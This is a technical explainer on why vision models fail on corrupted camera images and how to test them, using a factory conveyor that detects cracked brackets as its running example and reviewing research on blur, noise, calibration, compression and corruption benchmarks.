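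Even the original finding about texture is in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant's skin covered both the cat and the background, so the texture filled more of the image than the shape did. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They suppressed texture by smoothing the pictures with a filter that keeps strong edges, and they broke up local shape (small parts and the contours that join them) by cutting each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the tiles.

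| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture suppressed | Local shape broken up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN designed for phones | 76% | 22% |

Losing local shape hurt ResNet-50 far more than losing texture. The 28% may exaggerate the effect, because shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, and no filter removes texture completely. Still, the two ResNet-50 rows differ only in training, which is evidence against treating the weakness as a fixed property of CNNs.

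This dispute matters less for detecting a hairline crack, because texture and local shape are both small-scale features, and so is the crack. A cracked bracket has the same outline as a sound one, so a network that ignored fine detail could not tell them apart. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks adapt to the task. Those trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures relied more on colour.

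#### What blur and noise do to fine detail

Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Blur weakens the short waves most. For the standard bell-shaped blur, known as Gaussian blur, the fraction of a wave's strength that remains is

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/P^2}$$

where *s* is the width of the blur (its standard deviation) and *P* is the length of the wave, both in pixels. With *s* = 1, a wave 16 pixels long keeps 93% of its strength and a wave 4 pixels long keeps 29%. The bracket looks much the same and the crack has mostly gone.

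Noise also obscures this fine detail first, because random grain is equally strong at all frequencies, while ordinary pictures have most of their strength at low frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that a network can classify images using detail that people barely notice. They trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures stripped of everything except their high frequencies. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but the network still classified more than 50% of the pictures correctly. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to stop a network from relying on such detail, even though a little grain can destroy it.

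In one experiment, researchers added one wave pattern at a time to normal pictures, always at the same strength. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Because the researchers varied only the frequency, this is good evidence that frequency caused the difference in errors. Networks trained with added noise resisted high-frequency patterns much better but became more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. They also tend to do worse in fog and at low contrast.

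Frequency does not fully explain these failures. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, against 74% for a network with ordinary training. If frequency were all that mattered, training on the noise should have improved accuracy in fog. Fog also lowers contrast in a way that follows the scene, which random noise does not imitate.

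Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A sensitivity map for another network is therefore a poor guide to the deployed one.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

The next mechanism needs no loss of detail. Many CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values in each channel within a convenient range. Each layer computes

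$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where *x* is a value in the channel, *μ* and *σ* are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer calculates *μ* and *σ* from the current batch of pictures. A camera delivers one picture at a time, so in use the layer relies on averages that it stored during training.

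Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training pictures, its values follow a normal distribution, *γ* is 1 and *β* is 0. After normalisation the mean is 0, so half the values are positive and pass through the ReLU. Now a film of dust halves the contrast. If the channel's values are proportional to contrast, they halve too, to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1:

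$$\text{new mean}=\frac{1-2}{1}=-1 \qquad \text{new standard deviation}=\frac{0.5}{1}=0.5$$

The channel's values now have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so only the 2.3% that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean are positive. The average ReLU output falls from 0.40 to 0.004, which practically switches the channel off. No information has been lost before the ReLU, however, because adding 1 to each value and dividing by 0.5 would restore exactly the values that the next layer was trained to receive.

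The damage depends a good deal on the learned shift, *β*. With a *β* of 1, the share of values that pass would fall from 84% to 50%, which is bad but leaves the channel working. A real network has hundreds of channels with different shifts, and each layer feeds its distorted output to the next.

The arithmetic of stale averages is certain, but it is harder to say how much of a real failure they explain. An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that they can't be the only cause. Their network used group normalisation, which calculates the mean and standard deviation afresh from each picture, so it had no stored averages to go stale. Its accuracy still fell from about 87% on clean pictures to 43% on blurred ones.

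They then froze all the filters and retrained only the scales and shifts, *γ* and *β*, on blurred pictures. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77%. Doing the same for speckle noise, a grain that gets stronger in brighter areas, raised accuracy from 61% to 83%. So the filters were still picking up usable information from the corrupted pictures, but the network was weighting it wrongly. This retraining helps diagnose the failure but isn't a procedure for the field, because it used labelled pictures with the same corruption as the test. Recomputing only *μ* and *σ* on corrupted pictures would test the stored averages themselves, and it is also a remedy that takes little computation.

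### Why confidence can stay high

None of this would be so dangerous if the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here *f_k* is the score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, the result depends only on the gap between the scores. The formula has no term for how unusual the input is, so a gap of 4 gives 98% confidence for any image.

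A corruption that removes evidence can therefore produce a confident wrong answer, as with the overexposed crack. If the conveyor network was trained on the usual 99 sound brackets for every cracked one, its score for "sound" should exceed its score for "cracked" by ln 99, about 4.6, when a picture contains no evidence of a crack. Suppose that a clear crack shifts this difference by 10 towards "cracked", and that dust weakens the shift.

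| Lens | Effect of the crack on the gap | Answer for a cracked bracket | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | Cracked | 99.6% |
| Moderately dusty | 5 | Cracked | 60% |
| Very dusty | 1 | Sound | 97% |

The network's confidence drops when the evidence is mixed and rises again once the crack is almost invisible. A rule that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a worker would therefore catch the moderately dusty pictures but miss the very dusty ones.

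#### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*. For any ReLU network that meets a very mild condition, confidence in some class approaches 100%:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}}=1$$

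The proof relies on the fact that each ReLU either passes its input or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own function of this kind. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it, and a line that runs outward forever must eventually stay in a single region. From that point on, every score changes at a constant rate as *α* grows. One class has the fastest-rising score (the mild condition rules out ties), and its lead over the others grows without limit. With two classes and a lead of 0.5*α*, for example, confidence is 62% at *α* = 1 and 99.3% at *α* = 10.

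This cause is established for inputs that can move outward without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore measured confidence on images within the permitted range. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95% on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. It averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 83% on smoothed random noise. Both averages are lower than 95% but far above the 10% that would express complete uncertainty.

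In another test they multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Overexposure does roughly the same thing to a photograph, so the result is a concern for any camera near a bright door. But because the test started from noise, it doesn't provide an error rate for overexposed photographs. The corrupted medical images that Bungert and colleagues tested are closer to the conveyor's problem, and there too many errors could not be detected from the network's confidence.

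Rescaling the scores by a fixed factor after training cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data, because the top class's lead grows without limit as inputs get more distant and eventually overcomes any fixed factor. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a change to the network's design that does prevent it, an extra class whose score dominates those of the original classes far from the data. However, a dusty picture of a bracket isn't distant in this sense, so the extra class may not react to it.

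### What compression changes

The networks in these experiments mostly ran at full precision on large computers. A model on an edge device has usually been compressed. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights or whole channels that seem to contribute little. A developer can also choose a smaller model.

Quantisation and pruning may both make a network more likely to fail on corrupted pictures. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantisation rounds the weights, which slightly shifts the final scores. If rounding changes the gap between the top two scores by 0.3, the network gives the same answer for a clean picture with a gap of 4 but may give a different one for a corrupted picture with a gap of 0.2. Some devices also quantise the channel values, using a range that the developer set from clean pictures. Like the stored averages, that range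 may not fit corrupted pictures. Pruning may remove a channel that contributes little on clean pictures but helps on blurred ones. These risks are inferred from how the methods work, and the size of the effects has to be measured.

Tests by Burgert and colleagues give some evidence on whether small CNNs are more fragile. MobileNetV3, with 5.4 million parameters, kept the least accuracy of the 12 networks whether the researchers broke up local shape, suppressed texture or removed colour. But EfficientNet, with 30 million parameters, did almost as badly on local shape (24%), so size did not consistently predict fragility. Better training also more than doubled the score of a ResNet-50 without changing its architecture.

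#### A small model against a quantised one

Some edge devices now run vision-language models, which write answers to questions about an image. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two of them. SmolVLM2-500M has about 0.5 billion parameters, stored with 16 bits each, and needs about 1 gigabyte of memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits each, and needs about 4.5 gigabytes. Both ran on a powerful desktop graphics card, so the comparison doesn't show how fast or hot they would run on an edge device.

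Erol picked 100 pictures that both models had classified correctly and applied a fairly mild Gaussian blur, with a width of 2 pixels. Each model then got 97 right. With so few pictures, the true loss for either model could be from 0 to 7 percentage points, so the result rules out little beyond a large difference between them at this level of blur. He did not test noise.

To isolate quantisation, he ran the 16-bit version of the Qwen model on the same pictures:

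| Model | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M, 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% |

Erol's reading of the second and third rows, that quantisation adds 3 points of sensitivity to blur, is doubtful because he chose pictures that the 4-bit model had answered correctly. Only because of that choice does the 4-bit model start at 100%, and its score could then fall but not rise. The 16-bit model's starting score was not raised in this way, and the two models end with the same score. A fair test would choose the pictures without looking at either model's answers.

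The differences on clean pictures were much clearer. On 2,000 questions about photographs, the 4-bit Qwen model was right 55.6% of the time but about 99.9% confident in every answer, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. SmolVLM2 was right less often, 47.8% of the time, but its confidence was somewhat informative. Its answers above 90% confidence were right 72% of the time, and those between 50% and 60% were right 42% of the time. Erol calculated confidence from the probability of each piece of text in the answer, and short answers may raise that figure, but a threshold would not work for the Qwen model either way.

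When Erol asked SmolVLM2 whether it was true that an object in the picture was *not* shown, the model wrongly agreed in at least 98% of trials. The larger model answered correctly in 49% of trials on one set of pictures and 86% on the other. Anyone who uses such a model on the conveyor should avoid asking it to confirm that a bracket has no crack.

These two models differ in size, precision and design, so the experiment cannot show whether compression caused the differences in their behaviour. Other findings on quantisation are mixed. According to Erol, a 2025 study by Bouguerra and colleagues, *Can less precise be more reliable?*, found that quantising CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, changed its calibration, its detection of unfamiliar inputs and its robustness to shift. The effects depended on the training data and the quantisation method. Erol also cites evidence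 that 4-bit storage can improve or worsen calibration, depending on whether the original model's confidence was too low or too high. Tests of the original model therefore do not cover the compressed one.

#### When a missing detection becomes a misplaced one

The kind of error can matter as much as the number of errors. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested detectors and compact vision-language models that draw a box around a person. The test images contained adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead a model. A model can fail by drawing no box (an omission), drawing it around the patch (a substitution), or drawing it in any other wrong place (a displacement). Software that uses the model's output can notice a missing box, but a misplaced box looks the same as a correct one.

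The vision-language model InternVL3-2B failed almost entirely by omission on ordinary photographs. On pictures taken from a moving car, its omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6% of cases and its displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Grounding DINO Tiny, a detector that finds objects from a written description, changed in the same direction, and its substitutions rose from 3.4% to 16.6%. Detectors with a fixed list of classes still failed mostly by omission, as did YOLO-World, which works from descriptions like Grounding DINO.

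These percentages were measured with patches, so they do not apply to dust or blur. Liang and colleagues had also tuned the patches on the ordinary photographs, so part of the change may come from the patches rather than the models. With dust or blur, too, a model that fails visibly in one setting may fail invisibly in another. Two brackets pass on the conveyor each second, so a timer can raise the alarm if no box appears, but it cannot detect a box in the wrong place, which makes the air jet fire at an empty stretch of belt.

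## Testing with simulated corruptions

Testers can quickly estimate how a network will perform with a dusty lens or a warm sensor by running it on clean, labelled pictures that they have corrupted in software. The labels stay valid, and testers can apply every corruption at every strength to the same picture. Checking whether the results hold for a real camera requires pictures taken under those conditions.

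Testers list the ways the camera can fail, write an image operation to simulate each one, run the model over a range of severities, and report the worst results next to the average.

### Listing the failures

For the first step, engineers have a standard method called failure modes and effects analysis. They list how each part of a system can fail, with the causes and effects, and rank the failures by probability and seriousness. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, applied it to the front camera of a car. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image signal processor, found 26 failures, and noted whether each would lead to an altered image or none at all. For example, condensation on the lens alters the image, while condensation inside the body can stop the camera altogether. A timer detects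 missing images, so only the failures that alter images need to be tested with simulated corruptions.

They could not do the ranking because they had no data on how often each failure occurs. The conveyor's maintenance log might provide rough frequencies.

The study simulated 15 of the 26 failures. It excluded those that produce no image, are very rare or do not apply to its images, and merged those that look alike. It also excluded heat, sand and salt water because their effect on the image is "not univocally determined". A hot camera may produce grain, hot pixels or soft focus, so a test for a camera in a warm hall has to simulate each of these separately. The study's results for dead pixels do not cover hot pixels, which are bright, because the dead pixels it simulated were black.

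### Six detectors on damaged road pictures

Ceccarelli and Secci turned the 15 failures into 130 configurations, including 36 patterns of dirt, 25 strengths of blur and 16 patterns of scratches, but only one type of flare. They applied them all to about 500 pictures from KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, and ran six detectors that draw boxes around cars. Four of the detectors use one camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, compare pictures from a pair of cameras, only one of which had the simulated failure.

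The score is average precision, which is precision (the share of a detector's boxes that are correct) averaged over 40 levels of recall (the share of cars found). A box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70%. The single-camera detectors scored between 86% and 89% on clean images.

| Failure | Single-camera detectors |
|---|---|
| Coloured fringes from the lens left uncorrected, with blur (worst case) | 1–14% |
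| Loss of colour | Below 10% |
| Rain, worst of 5 patterns | 21–41% |
| Blur over 10×10 pixels | Below 60% |
| Flare | Down by 27 to 32 points |
| Scratched lens, worst of 16 patterns | 60–72% |
| Dirt, worst of 36 patterns | 74–78% |
| 500 dead pixels | Down by 4 points at most |
| Banding (faint dark stripes) | Down by 4 points at most |

A person could still make out the cars in the blurred images. Ice and condensation also had severe effects when they covered much of the image, and scores fell steadily as noise increased.

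The mild result for dirt gives little reason to expect the same on the conveyor. The test simulated dirt by pasting images over the scene, which may not reproduce the haze of a dust film, and a hairline crack is much harder to see through dirt than a car is. Dirt makes up 36 of the 130 configurations and flare only one, so an average over all 130 would look better than the results in the table.

Flare lowered the paired-camera detectors' scores less, probably because their second picture was clean, but they had their own weakness with colour fringes. Mild fringes cut Disp R-CNN's score for placing cars in three dimensions from 57.9% to 2.5%. Its score for boxes in the picture was still 79.8%, so checking only the boxes would not have revealed the failure.

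Two of the results are better evidence about the test than about the detectors. Several detectors scored 0% when the simulation skipped demosaicing, but the simulated pictures were also twice the normal width and height, which alone could explain the failure. A black vertical line through the middle of the picture raised Disp R-CNN's three-dimensional score by 5 points. It's hard to believe the line helped, so other differences of that size are also somewhat suspect.

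#### In a driving simulator

Ceccarelli and Secci tested 17 of the configurations in CARLA, a driving simulator, because a detector's score on single images does not show what a machine will do with a series of bad ones. A trained agent steered a car using only a front camera and a speed sensor. It drove 150 routes with clean images and the same 150 with each failure, for a total of 2,700 runs. Each failure affected every frame. A run failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

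The agent had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one black pixel and 6 with banding. It did worst with black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Its training had included blur and noise, but this did not make it safe at the strengths tested.

Some runs succeeded even with a completely black picture, because the road was straight and empty and the car kept going. Most collisions happened in turns. In other runs the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again. This counts as a failure but not as a collision, so how the corruptions rank depends on whether failures or collisions are counted. The conveyor network could likewise pass a test with little information from the image if most of the brackets were easy.

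### Turning a failure into an image operation

The physics of each failure suggests the operation. For the conveyor, a first set might look like this, with illustrative strengths:

| Failure | Operation | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film of dust | Dim the picture, then add an even haze | 95% of the light, plus 10 grey levels | 60%, plus 100 |
| Focus drift | Average over a disc | 1 pixel wide | 5 pixels |
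| Vibration | Average along a line, in several directions | 0.5 pixels long | 4 pixels |
| Warm sensor | Add shot noise and fixed bright pixels | As measured at 30 °C | As measured at 60 °C |
| Interference | Delete rows and move the rest up | 1 row | 10 rows |
| Overexposure | Multiply, then cut off at 255 | 1.1 times | 2 times |

Developers should add simulated noise and lost rows to the raw sensor readings, before demosaicing, because the image signal processor changes how they look. If they kept only processed images, they can add noise to those, but the result will be less realistic. After adding haze, the simulation should also shorten the exposure as the real camera would. Otherwise the network may fail because of extra brightness that would never occur in use.

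Developers who don't want to write their own operations often start with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation pictures:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse (isolated wrong pixels, as from bit errors)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
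- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to measure how a network handles damage it has not seen before. The set doesn't include lost rows, hot pixels or dirt on the lens, so even a network that scores well would be untested on half of the faults listed for the conveyor.

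Most of these operations also treat the picture as flat. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point in the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

$$I=R\,t+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

*R* is the clean picture, *A* is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, *d* is the distance and *β* sets the thickness of the fog. With *β* at 0.05 per metre, an object 2 metres away keeps 90% of its contrast and one 40 metres away keeps 14%. The equation for a dirty lens has the same form, but dirt affects near and far objects equally.

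Simulations that use depth can produce motion blur by turning the image into a cloud of points in space, moving a virtual camera through it and combining the views, so that near objects smear more than distant ones. They can simulate focus blur by splitting the scene into layers by distance and blurring each by a different amount. If a dataset doesn't include distances, a second network can estimate them from the image. These methods are needed for testing a camera that watches a loading yard, but add little for one that looks straight down at a belt, because everything in its view is at nearly the same distance.

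Severity numbers have no physical meaning of their own. Kar and colleagues matched theirs to ImageNet-C by adjusting each corruption until the damaged pictures were, on average, as similar to the originals as ImageNet-C's were, by a standard measure. Two corruptions that score the same on this measure may still differ in how likely or harmful they are. For the conveyor, it is better to tie severity to something a technician can measure, such as the sensor's temperature or the weeks since the last cleaning.

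### Scoring, and what an average hides

A network makes more errors in fog than in slightly brighter light, whatever its quality. To put corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption *c*, with *E* as the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{network}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

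The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates under defocus blur are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities, and a new network's are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45%. The rates sum to 200 for AlexNet and 120 for the new network, so the new network's corruption error is 120/200, or 60%. If its corruption error is also 60% on each of the other 14 corruptions, its mCE is 60%.

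Now take a second network with a corruption error of 50% on 14 corruptions that gets every single picture wrong on the fifteenth. If AlexNet averages 80% errors on that one, the second network's corruption error there is 100/80, or 125%. Its mCE is

$$\frac{14\times 50+125}{15}=55$$

The second network ranks ahead of the first, but it is useless in the hall if the fifteenth corruption is the one that occurs there. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes the failure even harder to spot, because a score of 125% doesn't look like total failure.

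Adding up the error rates across severity levels can hide a failure in the same way. A network with error rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100% at five severity levels has the same total as a network with 20% at every level, but the first network works until the corruption reaches a certain strength and then fails completely. If the corruption builds up slowly, as dust does, the operator could use that strength to decide when to clean the lens.

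A low mCE may also reflect a network's accuracy on clean images more than its resistance to corruption. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, much better than AlexNet, but its error rate on clean images was already much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared how far each network's error rate rose under corruption. Many of the newer networks did worse than AlexNet on this relative measure. The absolute error rate matters more for choosing a network to install, while the relative measure helps explain where the improvement came from.

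Overall error rates are unsuitable for the conveyor because they barely changed when dust hid many of the cracks. The test should count missed cracks and wrongly rejected brackets separately, report both for each combination, and mark the worst combination. The 20,000 test pictures contain about 200 cracked brackets, so a measured miss rate of 40% could be off by about 7 points either way. Narrowing that margin requires photographs of more cracked brackets, because running more corruptions on the same 200 does not reduce it.

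### How far ImageNet-C has aged

Scores on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, have improved a great deal since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for its largest network, which has 7 billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, which was trained on captioned images. The 19.6 does not apply to DINOv3-S, the small version distilled from the largest network.

A good ImageNet-C score may also come from training on similar corruptions, in which case it doesn't guarantee that a network can handle unfamiliar ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that networks trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen most ImageNet-C corruptions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. They easily found such pictures in LAION, one of these collections. They also compared the statistics of the features a trained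 network extracts from each dataset, and LAION was closer to ImageNet-C (a distance of about 40) than to their own new test set (about 70).

Prior exposure to a corruption during training is useful to someone with a definite list of failures to handle, because a network trained on blurred images from the web still copes with blur. The argument about prior exposure also doesn't apply to a small network trained only on clean pictures of brackets, because ImageNet-C's blur and noise are as new to it as they were to the networks of 2019.

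To get pictures that are new even to web-trained networks, Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
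- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each simulated corruption has five strengths, and the task is to assign each picture to one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on an answer.

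| Accuracy over all strengths | Best model | Best person | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 23.4% |

The best models matched or beat the best people, a large change from earlier comparisons. ResNet-50, the network closest in size to what an edge device can run, was far behind both, and on stickers it did little better than guessing (6.3%). People might have done better with more time.

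At the greatest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognized some objects from the background that was still visible. On a conveyor, the background wouldn't help a model detect defects, because the belt looks the same under a cracked bracket as under a sound one.

### Tests of vision-language models

The corruptions that most harm vision-language models are often not the ones that look worst. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine such models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 types of corruption, mostly at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image, resampling, which recalculates pixels to resize the image, did the most harm. Its strongest setting lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. Strong JPEG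 compression lowered scores by less than a point on average in the Qwen and InternVL families. The strongest shot noise lowered scores by 5 to 6 points for Qwen and Molmo models, but by 12 to 13 points for InternVL and Gemma models.

Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that resampling disturbs the small square patches into which these models divide an image. The result still matters in practice because nearly every vision system resizes images before the network receives them. A new camera resolution or a different resizing routine could harm performance even when the sensor works properly.

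Stronger corruption did not always cause larger losses. Simulated frosted glass cost the Qwen models 7.0 points at the lowest severity and 4.1 at the highest. Across all models and corruptions on MMBench, losses did not rise consistently with severity in 30% of cases. Testing only the highest severity, on the assumption that anything milder is safe, would miss these cases.

Their way of reporting would also suit the conveyor. Besides the average, they give the largest loss in any setting and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that share was 3.8% (5 of 133 settings), but the largest loss was 26 points. They also ran every model without images. Accuracy fell by 47 points on average on MMBench, but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of expert questions. Corruption can hardly lower accuracy much on questions that a model answers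 nearly as well without the image. The equivalent check on the conveyor is to compare every result with that of a program that always answers "sound".

The corruptions that matter also vary from test to test. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for 14 models that take in pictures, sound and text together. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.2% of the questions right with clean inputs. Heavy visual noise lowered its score by 10.6 points, motion blur by 1.9 and defocus blur by 0.5, while low resolution raised it very slightly.

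The two findings are less contradictory than they look. "Low resolution" and the resampling in the other test are different operations, and a model that also receives audio may not need a sharp picture. Kang and colleagues also had people remove damaged pictures and sounds that were no longer understandable, about a fifth of the total. With only 273 questions, differences of a point or two mean little. But relying on either test alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other's corruptions, so the deployed model needs to be tested on its own pictures.

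#### Changes that accuracy does not show

Even a complete table of accuracies misses part of the damage from corruption, because some wrong answers become right by luck. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built Bench-C to study this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 19 corruptions at five severities. They chose questions whose answers tend to change under corruption, so the percentages show how models fail but not how often they would fail in the field.

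| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 7 points because 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.8% changed from wrong to right. The models lost 23% of the answers they had originally got right, but lucky corrections hid part of that loss. Sui and colleagues found that such corrections became more common as the corruption grew stronger, which is a reason to distrust any corruption that appears to improve a model. Comparing each bracket's answer before and after corruption shows both kinds of change and requires no extra images.

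They also recorded how the models divided their probability among the possible answers. For each picture they measured the mismatch between confidence and correctness:

$$C=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if the answer is right}\\ p & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where *p* is the probability of the chosen answer. Answers that stayed right lost about 2 points of confidence on average, a small weakening that accuracy can't register.

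For answers that went from right to wrong, *C* rose by 0.679 on average, which allows a rough check on silent failures. If *p* is the confidence in the right answer before the damage and *q* is the confidence in the wrong answer after it, the rise is *q* − (1 − *p*), so *p* + *q* averages 1.679. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the average confidence in the wrong answers was at least 0.679.

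## Testing with real cameras and deciding how much evidence is enough

Most simulations add corruption to a finished picture, so they miss how the image signal processor (ISP) changes real noise, such as by turning grain into blotches or coloured specks. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) is more realistic because it simulates noise, blur, weather and sensor damage in the raw readings, but it leaves out the ISP's own errors, such as a wrong white balance.

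Simulations also tend to hold the camera's settings fixed and apply one fault at a time, so they leave out combined effects. For example, when dirt blocks the light, automatic exposure canVary the shutter time and add motion blur. The software between the sensor and the network can also alter the network's input while the application code stays the same. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) lists a new exposure policy, a hidden resizing step and dropped frames as examples.

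There is evidence that simulation can help a buyer choose between networks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared networks' scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real road photographs taken in bad conditions. The two scores correlated, and each network's worst-case simulated score tracked its real score better than its average simulated score did. But someone deciding whether to install a camera needs to know how accurate the network will be on real pictures, and simulation can get that badly wrong even when it ranks networks correctly. For example, two networks could score 80% and 70% in simulation but 60% and 40% on real pictures.

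### Photographing the same pictures under different light

Baek and colleagues used a real camera to make ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs. They showed 2,000 pictures, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, on a large screen in a blacked-out room with two ceiling lamps either on or off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used all 27 combinations of three sensitivity (ISO) settings, three shutter speeds and three apertures, plus five shots with automatic exposure. For the other 1,000 pictures, meant for tuning, they used 64 combinations.

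Room lighting affects a photograph of a screen less than one of an ordinary object, because a screen emits its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on matt A4 sheets and photographed them under six lighting arrangements that differed in strength and direction. They photographed each picture under each arrangement with the same 27 settings and five automatic shots, which produced the 192,000 photographs of ImageNet-ES Diverse.

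| Accuracy (parameters) | Originals | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, all manual settings | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, all manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

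ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 differ by about two points on the originals and by 19 on the automatic photographs of the screen, and EfficientNet-B0, the smaller network, is the better one. A test on clean pictures would not have revealed the larger gap.

Re-photographing a picture from a screen seems to reduce accuracy only slightly by itself, because ResNet-50 still got 80.1% right with the best single combination of settings. The effect is harder to tell for prints. ResNet-50 reached only 63.1% even with the best of the 27 settings for each individual picture, and the printing may account for part of the loss.

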